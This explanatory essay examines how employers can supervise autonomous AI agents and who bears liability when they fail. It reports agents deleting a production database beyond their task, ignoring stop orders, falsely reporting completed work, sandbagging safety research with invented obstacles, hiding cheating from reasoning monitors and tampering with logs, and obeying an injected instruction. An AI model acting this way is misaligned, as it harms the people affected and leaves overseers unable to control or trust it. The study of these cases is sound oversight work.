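In April 2026 a coding agent deleted the main database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car rental firms use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The agent was the programming tool Cursor, running Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, described the accident in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*. He wrote that some of his customers could not operate without the software, so the accident threatened businesses that had no say in the choice of agent.

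According to Financial Express' *AI Agent just destroyed our production data and confessed in writing*, which quotes Crane at length, the agent was working on a routine task when it ran into a credential mismatch, a problem with the login details that one piece of software presents to another. It tried to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's data. Nobody had asked it to delete anything, and it could have reported the mismatch and waited.

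The agent needed a token, roughly a password for software, to delete the volume. It found one in a file unrelated to its task. PocketOS had created this token to add and remove web domains, but it worked for every operation Railway offered, including deletion. The agent sent one command, Railway's system required no confirmation, and the volume was gone in nine seconds. The volume held live customer data and also the backups, because Railway kept them in the same place. PocketOS later recovered the data.

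PocketOS could have known some of this beforehand. Railway's documentation warned that wiping a volume deletes its backups, although Crane complained that the warning was buried. PocketOS could also have checked which files the agent could read and whether any contained a token. It is less clear whether the company could have discovered how much the token allowed. Crane says that Railway gave no warning of this and that he would never have stored the token if he had known. He has an interest in saying so, but Railway's chief executive also seemed surprised, replying that the deletion "1000% shouldn't be possible".

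Nobody could have known that this agent would respond to a login problem by deleting a volume. In the explanation it wrote afterwards, the agent quoted a relevant rule it had been given, which was never to run destructive git commands unless the user explicitly asked. Git tracks changes to code, and deleting a Railway volume is not a git command, so the rule did not literally cover the deletion. A human programmer would probably have understood that whoever wrote the rule would not want the database deleted either.

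The agent's explanation also described deleting a volume as far worse than the actions the rule mentioned. The model could therefore work out the rule's purpose when Crane asked about it, but had not applied that understanding when it acted. Baum writes more generally that a model may show a good understanding of safety rules in conversation but fail to follow them during a task. An employer who quizzes an agent about its instructions before putting it to work may learn little about whether it will obey them.

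The deletion took nine seconds. Crane knew what had happened soon enough to contact Railway's chief executive within ten minutes, which was too late to stop the deletion but may have helped with the recovery.

Firms that use coding agents today would find it harder than PocketOS to argue that nobody could have foreseen an accidental deletion. In July 2026 the Russian security site SecurityLab published Antipov (2026), *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я» — так ИИ сообщил о своей ошибке*, which reported that a newer model, Claude Opus 5, had mistaken a live database for a test one. Backups restored only part of the data. In September, TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covered an allegation that Claude Code had wiped a developer's files. These reports don't show how often agents delete things by accident, but they have made the risk public. The anaesthetist in *Roe* would likewise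 have had a much weaker case after 1951, when a textbook described the invisible cracks.

### What the agent writes about its reasons

When Crane asked the agent why it had deleted the volume, it wrote that it had guessed the deletion would affect only the company's test system, without checking this or reading Railway's documentation. The Verge's *PocketOS maker says an AI agent “deleted our production database in 9 seconds”* advised readers to be skeptical of the details because some came from the chatbot itself.

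Parts of the explanation deserve more trust than others. A log could settle whether the agent read the documentation, but its claim that it "guessed" is about why it acted. To answer Crane, the model most likely reread the record of the session and produced a plausible explanation, as an outsider with the same record might have done. The explanation could be correct, but the fact that the agent wrote it gives little extra reason to believe it.

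The reasoning a model writes before it acts is better evidence. Many models now produce such text, known as a chain of thought. In *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025), Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI had one model read another's reasoning during programming tasks and look for cheating. They found that this could be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. Argon's thoughts on refunds are an example of what this monitoring can reveal. The Korea Times opinion piece *Distorted intelligence at the AI frontier* (2026) describes another. OpenAI's agents reportedly wrote that attacking an external system was "outside intended scope", and then that they should continue. A list of commands would have shown the attack, but not that the agents had identified the limit they were crossing.

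Models can also leave the decisive consideration out of their written reasoning. Baker and colleagues found that this can happen when developers penalise a model for writing about cheating in its reasoning. With too much of this training, the model learned to hide its intention to cheat and still cheated at a significant rate. Anyone who judged the model by its reasoning would have overestimated its improvement.

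Google avoids training its models directly against its monitors, to keep the models' reasoning useful for monitoring, according to the safety report that the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). Mowshowitz interprets the report to mean that Argon can often defeat such monitoring when it has a motive to, but performs worse on hard tasks when it does.

Some developers have accidentally graded models' written reasoning during training. Redwood Research notes in *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* that Anthropic exposed the written reasoning of several models to grading in 8% of their reinforcement learning episodes. One of them was Claude Opus 4.6, the model in the PocketOS case. The mistake doesn't show that the model's reasoning was misleading, and OpenAI investigated the same mistake in its own models and concluded that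 the effect was probably small. But how far an employer can trust an agent's reasoning depends partly on training details that only the developer can check.

Sometimes the reasoning contains no visible decision. OpenAI noticed that its GPT-6 Astra model was doing poor work on AI safety research. The model added unnecessary steps, abandoned solutions that worked and reported obstacles that did not exist. In most of these sessions its reasoning showed no obvious decision to underperform, and OpenAI's monitors did not flag the behaviour as misalignment. In a follow-up test, OpenAI gave the model matched coding tasks, described either as AI capabilities work or as safety research. Astra completed about 16% of the hidden checklist items under the first description and about 10% under the second (Mowshowitz, *GPT-6 Astra Covertly Underperforms on Safety Research Tasks*). An OpenAI researcher said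 there was no evidence that this was strategic. He thought a simpler explanation was that the model found the tasks suspicious but did not want to refuse openly. OpenAI could only guess at the cause, even though it has far better access to the model than any customer has.

The UK's AI Security Institute doesn't expect AI systems to become easier to monitor soon, because its pre-deployment tests indicate that several properties that make monitoring possible are weakening (AISI, *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*, 2026).

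Employers also rely on agents to report when a job is done, and these reports can be false too. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) gave six agents email accounts, a chat server, file storage and the ability to run commands. Twenty AI researchers spent two weeks interacting with the agents and trying to make them fail. In several cases, an agent reported that it had completed a task, but the state of the system contradicted the report.

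In one of these cases, a researcher emailed a secret to an agent called Ash and then asked it to delete the message. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so with the researcher's approval it reset its email setup, then said the secret was gone. Ash's owner opened the mailbox on the email provider's website and found the message still there. He also had to reinstall the agent's email. Shapira and colleagues were looking for failures and did not try to estimate how often they occur, so an employer can't use the study to work out what proportion of agents' reports are false. The case is still a reason to check the mailbox before accepting an agent's report that it has deleted a message.

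Even an accurate report may mislead a busy reader. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks and examined 681 runs in which two judges agreed that the agent had exploited one. In 291 of these runs (42.7%), the agent identified the shortcut in its own text but presented it as a successful strategy. A manager who wanted to know whether the project had worked would have read that it had, though an expert who read the text closely might have caught the problem.

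### Employers cannot read people's minds either

An employer can supervise workers without being able to observe their reasoning. If a manager asks a clerk why she sent a letter to the wrong address, she may not remember, may invent a reason without noticing, or may lie. Employers have always dealt with this by supervising conduct. They put new staff on probation, read a sample of their letters and pay attention to complaints. The law requires no more of them, and the hospital in *Cassidy* was liable although nobody had explained the injury.

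The agent is in some ways easier to study than the clerk. The firm can log everything it does and read its reasoning, though the reasoning may be of limited value. The firm can also test the agent on a thousand invented debtors before it writes to a real one, and no clerk would accept that much testing.

This is a good objection to the idea that supervision requires knowing why an agent acts, but it is less convincing about prediction. A manager who has watched a clerk for three months can predict, though not always correctly, how she will act in new situations, because he has a lifetime of experience with other people. If she refuses to read out a customer's bank details over the phone, he can expect her not to put them in a letter to a stranger. If she understands why she mustn't threaten debtors, she will probably remember not to on a busy day.

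The same inference can fail badly with an agent. Shapira and colleagues planted private information in an agent's mailbox and had a stranger ask for it. The agent refused when the stranger asked directly for a social security number contained in one email, but when asked to forward the whole email, it sent the number along with bank and medical details. A manager who had seen only the refusal would have thought the agent was careful with private data.

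Instructions can also have unexpected effects. When OpenAI told Astra to be careful, the gap between its safety work and its other work grew by half. Mowshowitz notes that the company's earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had not shown the problem, so a firm that had used Sol for months and then upgraded would have had no warning from its own experience. Employers of human clerks don't face this kind of overnight change.

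Another weakness of trial runs is that a system may behave differently when it recognises that it is being tested. Argon recognises tests much more often than earlier Gemini models did, and Mowshowitz finds mixed evidence on whether this affects the results. Clerks behave better during probation, but managers have a fair idea of how much to discount for it.

Some unexpected behavior isn't dangerous. The agents in *Agents of Chaos* had the means to work on their own for long periods but rarely did. They kept asking their owners for detailed instructions, even when an owner had told them to act autonomously. Faulty scheduling software may partly explain this.

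An employer can still estimate how often an agent will make mistakes in familiar situations. If the collections agent has sent 10,000 reminders and 12 have gone to the wrong person, the firm can reasonably expect about one such error in the next thousand, so long as the model, the instructions and the kind of debtor stay about the same. The estimate is much less reliable for situations that were rare among the 10,000, such as a debtor who has moved and shares a name with someone else. A clerk is more dependable in such situations because she has a general sense of what her employer would want. It is hard to say how much more dependable, since most of the evidence about agents comes from cases people reported because something went wrong.

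The firm in the invoice case could therefore truthfully say that it could not have predicted a threat to this particular woman, but that may not help it much in a negligence claim. Courts generally require only that the kind of harm was foreseeable, not the exact way it came about. A firm that lets software trace debtors and send them demands can foresee that some demands will reach people who owe it nothing.

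## Can a person supervise the system while it works?

A firm that can foresee some misdirected demands could ask an employee to catch them. Whether she can catch them depends mostly on how many decisions the agent makes and how quickly it acts on them. One person can properly check a few slow decisions, but not thousands a day. Experiments also suggest that reviewers approve many actions they should refuse, even when the system waits for their approval.

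The employee could approve each demand before the agent sends it, but then the agent would no longer be fully autonomous in the sense used here. She could instead watch the agent's log and step in when something looks wrong. Most of the research is about approval. Watching is probably harder, because an approval request shows the supervisor where to look.

### What the supervisor needs

If the firm has an experienced credit controller supervise the agent, she still needs time between its decision and the effect, and in the PocketOS deletion she would have had nine seconds.

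The controller also needs the right information. The demand to the wrong woman looks fine by itself because the name and amount match the firm's records. To see the mistake, the controller has to know that the address came from a web search and that the agent never compared dates of birth.

A supervisor has to be competent to judge what she sees. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) notes that the people who oversee running systems are typically experts in the subject or in detecting AI failures, because both monitoring and intervening require expert judgment. A credit controller knows what a lawful demand for payment looks like, but she may not know that an AI agent can report a check it never made.

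A supervisor needs the authority to stop the agent without asking a director first, and a stop control that works. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026), Yan describes a safety researcher who had told an agent to confirm before acting. It began deleting messages from her real inbox anyway, and continued when she told it to stop, even though she had the authority to give that order.

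Finally, the controller needs a reason to stay alert. If 999 demands in 1,000 are correct, she can approve everything and almost always be right. Her manager will notice if the queue gets longer, but he may never hear about a mistake she caught.

### Trusting the machine too much or too little

Automation bias is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough. Research on it began in aviation. Mayrhofer recounts that pilots often failed to monitor their autopilots properly or accepted poor flight plans from them.

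Supervisors can also lose attention. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises a long line of research in which people miss a larger share of signals as the signals become rarer and the watch gets longer. An agent that makes fewer mistakes is safer overall, but each remaining mistake is harder for a supervisor to catch.

In an older study that Mayrhofer describes, Jussupow and colleagues (2021) asked doctors to make diagnoses from radiological data. Doctors without AI advice were right about 77% of the time. Correct advice raised this to about 90%, and incorrect advice lowered it to about 55%. Novices tended to doubt themselves when the system disagreed with them. Experienced doctors more often examined the advice or ignored it, but those who examined it often failed to look for evidence against it.

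People sometimes follow an AI's wrong answer even on easy tasks, not only on difficult diagnoses, where an unsure doctor may reasonably defer. Liel and Zalmanson (2022) asked people to pick the item that matched another in length, which people working alone got right about 98% of the time. When a supposed AI gave the wrong answer, people followed it in about 27% of the tasks, compared with 19% when the same wrong answer supposedly came from other people.

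People also make the opposite error and reject good output, which researchers call algorithm aversion. Dietvorst and colleagues (2015) had people watch a statistical model and a human make forecasts, then choose which to rely on. Those who had seen the model make mistakes tended to prefer the human, even when they had seen the model do better overall. The credit controller might react similarly after one embarrassing letter and start blocking correct demands. That would mostly cost her firm money, but other rejections can hurt outsiders, such as when a supervisor releases a suspicious payment that an agent correctly froze and a fraudster gets someone's savings.

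Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues asked 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany to make hiring or lending decisions with AI recommendations. Some received advice from a system built to be fair and others from a generic system that discriminated. The professionals were equally likely to follow either. The EU Policy Lab (2024), the European Commission unit that reported on the project, found that they largely ignored the advice. It later added that the fair system reduced gender bias but that the professionals' own biases still influenced their decisions (EU Policy Lab, 2025). So these overseers were not especially deferential, but they didn't do what an employer would be paying them to do, which is to follow the good system more than the bad one.

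### Approving what an agent proposes

Those studies mostly concern advice on a single decision. An agent's request for approval can be harder to judge, because the problem may lie in something it did ten steps earlier. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the auditor only the summary totals. The agent follows instructions hidden in a vendor's note and copies the raw invoice rows into a file called report.csv, then asks for permission to send the file to the auditor. The request looks harmless because the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name doesn't reveal what the file contains.

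They tested 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests, half of them unsafe. Each volunteer used one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details, such as file and recipient | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
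| Those details, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
| The same facts, arranged to show the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Arranging it better may have helped too, but with 20 people per screen, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. People approved 7 of 30 violations that depended on a chain of several steps, whichever arrangement they saw.

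Even with the best screen, people approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. They were unpaid volunteers, and professionals might do better. But half of the requests they saw were unsafe, which gave them an advantage the credit controller lacks. Hossain and colleagues expect habit to become the main danger when violations are rare.

Yan's experiment concerned actions that were merely unnecessary. In it, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an assistant through a simulated day of 18 actions, 7 of which went beyond what the user had asked for. People who had to approve every action allowed 40% of the unrequested ones. They allowed a call to the airport 88% of the time, reading private messages 35% of the time, and posting publicly that the user was travelling 21% of the time. Some of these approvals weren't really mistakes, because a person may welcome a call to the airport.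 It is harder to explain why about a third of people would let an assistant read private messages when no task required it.

Another group set rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 81% of the rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They saw fewer prompts than the first group but approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, so prompt fatigue can't be the whole explanation. Part of the gap may reflect who saw the prompts, since people who had chosen "never" for a category weren't asked about it again. Yan also assigned some later recruits only to this group, which makes the groups less comparable. Participants in all groups reported a high sense of control, so an employer shouldn't take a supervisor's confidence as evidence that the supervision works.

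There is less data from real use. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents causing trouble with files. In 80, the user had let the agent act without asking, often through what programmers call "YOLO mode", to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt had given the user too little information. For example, a request to run a file called setup.py looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run whatever code the file contains. Because these are all reports of problems, they can't be used to estimate how often users approve harmful actions in general. They are consistent with Anthropic's finding that, among its customers, the most experienced users were the most likely to turn off manual approval.

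Reviewers who notice a mistake do not always correct it. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI system's assessments of teaching videos, including some assessments with planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and wrongly objected to 10% of the correct assessments. After seeing the system's ratings, they revised their own in 21% of cases where the system was wrong and 17% where it was right, so their revisions had little to do with whether it had made a mistake.

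### What helps reviewers, and what it costs

Mayrhofer uses the older experiments to work out how an employer could help its reviewers. It could make them write down their own opinion before they see the machine's, since the doctors seemed to ignore wrong advice more often when it came after their own assessment. It could also show them advice from more than one AI system, since people in Liel and Zalmanson's tests followed a wrong answer much less when a second system gave the right one. Employers can also tell reviewers why the task matters, how well the system usually performs and how it reaches its conclusions, and train them to question both its judgment and their own.

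Some of these measures work against each other. Training and experience help a reviewer understand the system, but long experience of a system that works well also encourages her to stop checking it, and seeing it fail may make her distrust it too much. Explanations help only if they are accurate and she can follow them. The benefit of these measures also depends on the task. Mayrhofer cites a study of school staffing decisions that found no automation bias.

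She also points out that a reviewer adds little unless they consider something the agent missed. Even a conscientious controller will approve the same wrong letters if, like the agent, they check only whether the names match.

Mayrhofer's suggestions apply to systems whose output a person can accept or reject before it does damage. They improve each review but don't reduce the number of reviews, and several make each one slower. If writing down an opinion first adds one minute to each review, reviewing 5,000 decisions takes another 83 hours.

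### Five thousand decisions a day

If the collections agent makes 5,000 decisions a day and a proper review of each takes two minutes, reviewing them all would take about 167 hours, or 21 people working eight hours without a break. A firm that bought the agent to save labour is unlikely to hire that many reviewers.

Seven people could get through the 5,000 requests if they hurried and spent 38.6 seconds on each, the median time for volunteers who had the full log in Hossain and colleagues' experiment. But those volunteers approved about a third of the unsafe requests.

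Suppose that five of the 5,000 decisions are harmful. If the 21 reviewers performed like the experts in *EduPanel*, they would catch about two of the five and object to about 500 good decisions. Somebody would have to recheck the objections, and would soon learn that nearly all of them were wrong. The teaching experts did a different job, so these numbers are only illustrative, but any reviewer with a modest rate of false alarms has this problem when harmful decisions are so rare.

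The firm might instead check a random 2%, or 100 decisions, which one person can review in three hours and 20 minutes. Each harmful decision has a 98% chance of being left out of the sample, so the chance of missing all five is 0.98⁵, or about 90%. A reviewer who never errs would therefore catch at least one on about 10% of days. If she recognises only 44% of the harmful decisions she sees, this falls to about 4%. To catch at least one on 90% of days, the firm would need eight reviewers who never err to check roughly 37% of all decisions.

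A small sample is more useful for discovering that the agent has a recurring fault. If the agent makes five harmful decisions a day, a perfect reviewer who checks 2% of decisions has about an 87% chance of seeing at least one harmful decision within 20 working days. She can then have the fault repaired to protect future debtors, but by then about 100 people may have received letters they should never have been sent.

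Chris Painter made a similar point about scale to a US Senate subcommittee on 30 September 2026. He is president of METR, a nonprofit that works with AI developers to study their models. He said that agents' speed and volume often make detailed human supervision impossible, and that companies rely on AI systems to monitor other AI systems (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident*).

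Painter's main example was the OpenAI test that led to the attack on Hugging Face. He testified that OpenAI launched about 10,000 agents (Liu, 2026, *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack*). Roughly 1,200 of them joined a shared message board, where they exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 took part in the attack. A person who spent 30 seconds on each message or file would need 73 eight-hour days to read them all. Painter also said that the agents spent days trying to conceal their cheating, partly by interfering with logs, so even a diligent reader might have been misled by the record.

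Few employers run 10,000 agents at once, and Painter limited his claim to "often". But his point applies even when agents behave well. The collections agent is honest and fairly ordinary, and it already produces too much work for one person to follow.

### Who takes the blame

A firm may still appoint a supervisor because a customer, an insurer or a law on human oversight requires one. If she cannot really control the system, her main function may be to take the blame for what it does.

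In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, a researcher who studies the social effects of automation, argues that when an automated system fails, people may misattribute responsibility to a human who had limited control over it. Her examples include the Three Mile Island nuclear accident and the crash of an Air France airliner. She calls that person a moral crumple zone, after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. In her analogy, as summarised by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers in industry, the human operator absorbs the blame and so protects the technology's reputation.

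A crash in Tempe, Arizona, is a good test of her argument. On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked her bicycle across a road. Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel, and her job was to watch the road and take over if necessary.

The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents in the United States, reported in 2019 that the car's sensors had detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian. Uber had also programmed the system to delay emergency braking for one second, to avoid braking for false alarms. Vasquez looked up only about a second before the car hit Herzberg. The NTSB found that the probable cause was Vasquez's failure to monitor the road because she was looking at her phone, and concluded that an attentive driver would probably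 have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force.

The same report criticised Uber heavily. The company had cut the number of people in each test car from two to one. It had video of its drivers at work but rarely used it to check whether they were paying attention. The NTSB's list of contributing causes included Uber's inadequate assessment of safety risks, its ineffective oversight of drivers and its failure to deal with their loss of attention.

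Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In March 2019 the county attorney who reviewed the case wrote that there was no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023, and the court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation.

Elish's argument explains only part of this. Vasquez had a steering wheel, a brake and, according to the NTSB, enough time to react, so she had more control than the term "moral crumple zone" implies. She also did her job badly. But Uber had asked one person to watch the road, night after night, in a car that usually drove itself, and seldom checked whether she was doing it. Decades of research on attention suggested that somebody would eventually look away. The criminal proceedings addressed her lapse but not how Uber had designed the job.

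Compensation worked differently, because Uber settled with members of Herzberg's family within two weeks of the crash rather than leaving the driver to pay. Vicarious liability makes employers more likely to pay. If the credit controller carelessly approves the demand sent to the wrong woman, the firm is liable for the mistake, and nobody has to decide whether an AI agent can commit a wrong.

That route is less useful if the controller had 5,000 decisions to review in a day. No reasonable person could have caught the mistake, so the controller was probably not negligent. The injured woman would have to argue that the firm itself was negligent in relying on a check that could not work. Her argument would be fairly good, since the firm could have calculated in advance that the workload was too large.

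### Where human review works

But human review can work well when decisions are few, slow, easy to reverse or easy to check, and many agents still do this kind of work. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study by Pan and colleagues of 86 deployed systems. Of these, 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and about 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results.

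If an action can be reversed, a supervisor who missed a mistake can still correct it. Mondaq's *AI Agents Shouldn’t Go Where Humans Cannot See*, an opinion article, says that an agent which tidies mailboxes and files usually leaves some way to recover from a mistake, even if that means an embarrassing apology. The article treats agents that make payments or control physical equipment as more worrying, because the consequences are greater and the operations are harder to follow. It concludes that keeping a person in the loop is now impossible in the situations that need it most. That seems too strong for payments in general, though it is more convincing for thousands of small payments a minute. A firm that makes three large transfers a week can have someone telephone the recipient before each one, however complicated the agent's reasoning was.

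Supervision is also easier when the result is easy to check, even if the work was difficult. Tracing a debtor who has moved may take the agent 40 steps, but the controller can compare the date of birth on the old account with the one at the new address in a few seconds, without needing to understand the search.

The firm could therefore ask her to approve only the threats of court action. If 40 of the 5,000 daily decisions are threats, she can spend five minutes on each and finish in three hours and 20 minutes, as long as the 2% sample would have taken. She would see every threat before it went out, and the agent would still send ordinary reminders by itself.

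She would still have to stay alert. If one threat in 1,000 is addressed to the wrong person, she will come across one about every five weeks, and it is hard to keep comparing dates of birth with full attention for that long. Ordinary software can do this comparison reliably.

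## What can an employer control without watching every decision?

The invoice firm could have an ordinary program compare dates of birth and block any threat of court action when they differ. The program would check every threat without anyone having to read them. Businesses used controls like this long before AI. A shop assistant can't open the safe, a junior buyer can't sign for more than £500, and an auditor reads a sample of the year's receipts. The manager sets the conditions of the work in advance and doesn't intervene in most individual decisions.

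Regulators increasingly expect firms to need such controls for AI agents. Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said in June 2026 that relying on a human in the loop for every action was unlikely to be realistic, according to FStech's *Bank of England warns agentic AI could require new regulatory approach*.

### Choosing the task and testing the agent

The firm first controls which tasks it gives the agent. It could let the agent send reminders to customers at their known addresses, and leave tracing and threats to the credit controller. The agent would then not have looked for the woman who shares a customer's name. It might still chase a customer who had already paid, if the accounts were out of date. The firm would also save less labour, so it has a reason to hand over the whole job.

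Before connecting the agent to real email, the firm could test it on a thousand invented debtors. The test would probably show that the agent accepts a matching name as proof of identity, but only if somebody thought to include debtors who had moved and shared names with other people. A one-day test would also miss the change in the agent's tone, because the agent adopted firmer wording only after it had data on which letters brought in money. The firm would have to repeat its tests whenever the supplier changed the model.

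Many firms leave part of this work to the supplier. In a survey of UK financial firms by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), summarised in Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), 81% relied on suppliers' assurances and contract terms for their most important outside AI systems. A supplier can test whether its agent writes polite letters, but it has never seen the firm's customer records, so it doesn't know how many of the addresses are wrong.

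### Limiting what the agent can do

Employers can make some mistakes impossible by limiting what an AI system can access. Without a web search tool, the collections agent could not have found the woman's address. But it would have kept writing to the customer's old address, where a new tenant might open a threat meant for someone else.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) distinguishes access control, which covers the data a system can reach, from action control, which covers what the system may do with that data when it acts. The date-of-birth program is an action control. It doesn't limit the agent's searches, but it prevents the agent from sending a threat without a match. The program would have stopped the letter to the woman, but it would not stop a threat to the right customer over a debt he had settled last week.

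A spending limit is less useful here than for an agent that buys things, because the collections agent mostly brings money in. The firm could still cap the discounts the agent offers and the number of threats it sends. Bank Underground's *Could financial infrastructure be used to govern AI agents?* (2025) proposes similar caps, by value or by volume, for digital wallets that agents control. If the firm capped threats at 40 a day, a new fault could not cause the agent to send 4,000 overnight, but the woman's letter would still have gone out within the cap.

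If the credit controller had to approve threats of court action, she could catch the letter to the woman. The firm could also require approval for other acts whose effects it cannot undo, such as a report to a credit agency. It can correct the report later, but by then someone may have been refused a mortgage. The weak point is deciding which letters need approval. "It would be a shame if this affected your credit record" could be a threat or a reminder. If the agent makes that decision and mistakes a threat for a reminder, the controller never sees the letter.

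### Finding mistakes and stopping the agent

After the solicitor's letter arrives, the firm can use its logs to see how the agent found the address and who else received a demand through the same kind of search. It can then write to those people before they pay money they don't owe. Logs don't prevent anything by themselves, and they only help afterwards if the firm stores them where the agent cannot change them.

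Random audits can find a recurring fault but are likely to miss a mistake in a single letter. The firm can improve its chances by checking risky decisions more often. Suppose 50 of the day's 5,000 decisions involve an address the agent found on the web. A random 2% sample would include about one of them, but the controller could check all 50 and spend the rest of her time on the others. She would then check fewer of those others, and so miss more mistakes of kinds the firm had not thought of as risky.

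The firm can set an alarm for when a number moves outside its usual range. If threats rise from 40 a day to 80, or complaints double, somebody should find out why. This would probably reveal the agent's drift towards harsher wording, but not the single wrong letter. It could also miss people who are frightened into paying, because they may never complain and the accounts record their payments as successes.

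A stop control protects the next debtor but not the woman. It should cut off the agent's access to email, because an instruction to stop works only if the agent obeys it. Someone also has to know when to use the control and be willing to leave invoices uncollected while the firm investigates. Knight Capital, an American brokerage, had not settled when to stop its system before it needed to do so.

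### Knight Capital

On 1 August 2012, Knight Capital's automated trading system made about four million mistaken trades in 45 minutes, or roughly 1,500 a second. The firm lost more than $460 million. The system followed rules that people had written, so it was not an AI agent in the modern sense, but nobody could have approved its decisions one at a time. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) investigated and issued an order, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), which Knight accepted without admitting or denying the findings.

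Part of Knight's system split each customer's order into smaller ones and sent those to the exchanges. It still contained an old function called Power Peg, which Knight had stopped using in 2003. Power Peg had counted the shares traded and stopped when the customer's order was complete. In 2005 Knight moved the counter elsewhere in the code and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it.

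In July 2012 Knight wrote new code for a New York Stock Exchange programme, reusing the software switch that had once turned on an older function called Power Peg. A technician installed the new code on only seven of the eight servers. When the market opened on 1 August, orders that reached the eighth server activated Power Peg, which had no working counter and so kept sending orders. While trying to fill 212 customer orders, Knight traded 397 million shares.

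From about 8:01 that morning, an internal system sent staff 97 emails that mentioned the error "Power Peg disabled", but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and staff generally did not read them. After the market opened, senior staff noticed a large position building up in one account, but their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit and lagged when trading was heavy. The technology team tried to repair the system while it was still trading. At one point they removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated Power Peg on those as well.

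Knight had set a $2 million limit on that account but had not connected it to anything that could block an order. By the end, Knight held unwanted positions of about $6.65 billion. If they had built up in the account at a steady rate, they would have passed the limit in about a second. A person watching the screen could not have reacted that fast, but an automatic block could have.

The SEC also found that Knight had no control that compared the orders leaving the system with the orders entering it. Knight did not require a second technician to check the installation, a check the SEC thought could have prevented the incident. The firm also lacked adequate guidance on when staff should disconnect a malfunctioning system from the market.

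Knight had broken the market access rule, which the SEC adopted in 2010. The rule requires brokers with direct market access to maintain risk controls and supervisory procedures "reasonably designed" to manage the risks. These must prevent orders that exceed preset financial limits or are plainly erroneous. The broker must also review its controls regularly, and its chief executive must certify them each year. Knight paid a $12 million penalty, and the SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule.

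Because automated trading is so fast, the market access rule requires brokers to build controls in advance, but it does not require a person to watch each order. A broker could therefore hardly defend itself by arguing that its system was too fast to supervise. A court might reject a similar argument from an employer sued for negligence over an AI agent, although the rule applies only to brokers and does not give injured people a right to compensation.

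Knight's problem was easier to control than the invoice firm's in one respect. Its mistake appeared as a very large number, so a limit on that number could have stopped it. A limit on amounts would not have caught the invoice firm's mistake, because a £300 demand looks the same whether it goes to the right customer or the wrong woman.

Knight had also learned too little from an earlier accident. In October 2011 it lost nearly $7.5 million when one of its trading desks used leftover test data to generate live quotes. It fixed that desk's system but did not check broadly whether its other systems could send erroneous orders. The invoice firm could make the same mistake by adding a date-of-birth check after the solicitor's letter without checking what else the agent accepts as proof.

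### What brokerage regulators ask about AI agents

American brokers now use AI agents under supervision rules that predate the agents. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), the industry body that oversees them, requires each firm to have a reasonably designed supervisory system that suits its business. FINRA's *GenAI*, part of its 2026 report on the industry, applies this requirement to AI agents and suggests that firms consider how to monitor an agent's access to systems and data, where to require human oversight, how to track what the agent does and decides, and how to restrict its behaviour.

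These are suggestions, and FINRA does not specify which actions need approval or how many records a firm should check. In a January 2026 post, *Emerging Trend in GenAI*, FINRA executive Ruppert acknowledges that agents may lack the transparency and predictability that traditional supervision assumes, but adds no new requirements. Steve Randich, FINRA's chief information officer, said in October that firms' supervisory obligations "don't change because of AI" (IT Brew's *How FINRA is using AI*).

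This approach lets a firm fit its controls to the work, since an agent that summarises documents needs less oversight than one that trades. But a firm may not learn whether its controls were reasonable until something goes wrong or an examiner visits. According to National Law Review's *When the Call Is Coming From Inside the Machine*, the SEC's examination priorities for 2027 include firms' procedures for monitoring the AI they use in trading and back-office work.

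The FCA's November 2026 guidance puts more emphasis on individuals. Senior managers must take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks of the AI in their part of the business, and they remain responsible when an outside supplier provides the agent (Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*). Most of these agents are not yet fully autonomous. In the survey of UK financial firms, 80% of those that answered in full had deployed agents, but only 2% reported agents with broad autonomy.

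### Incentives, monitoring and enforcement

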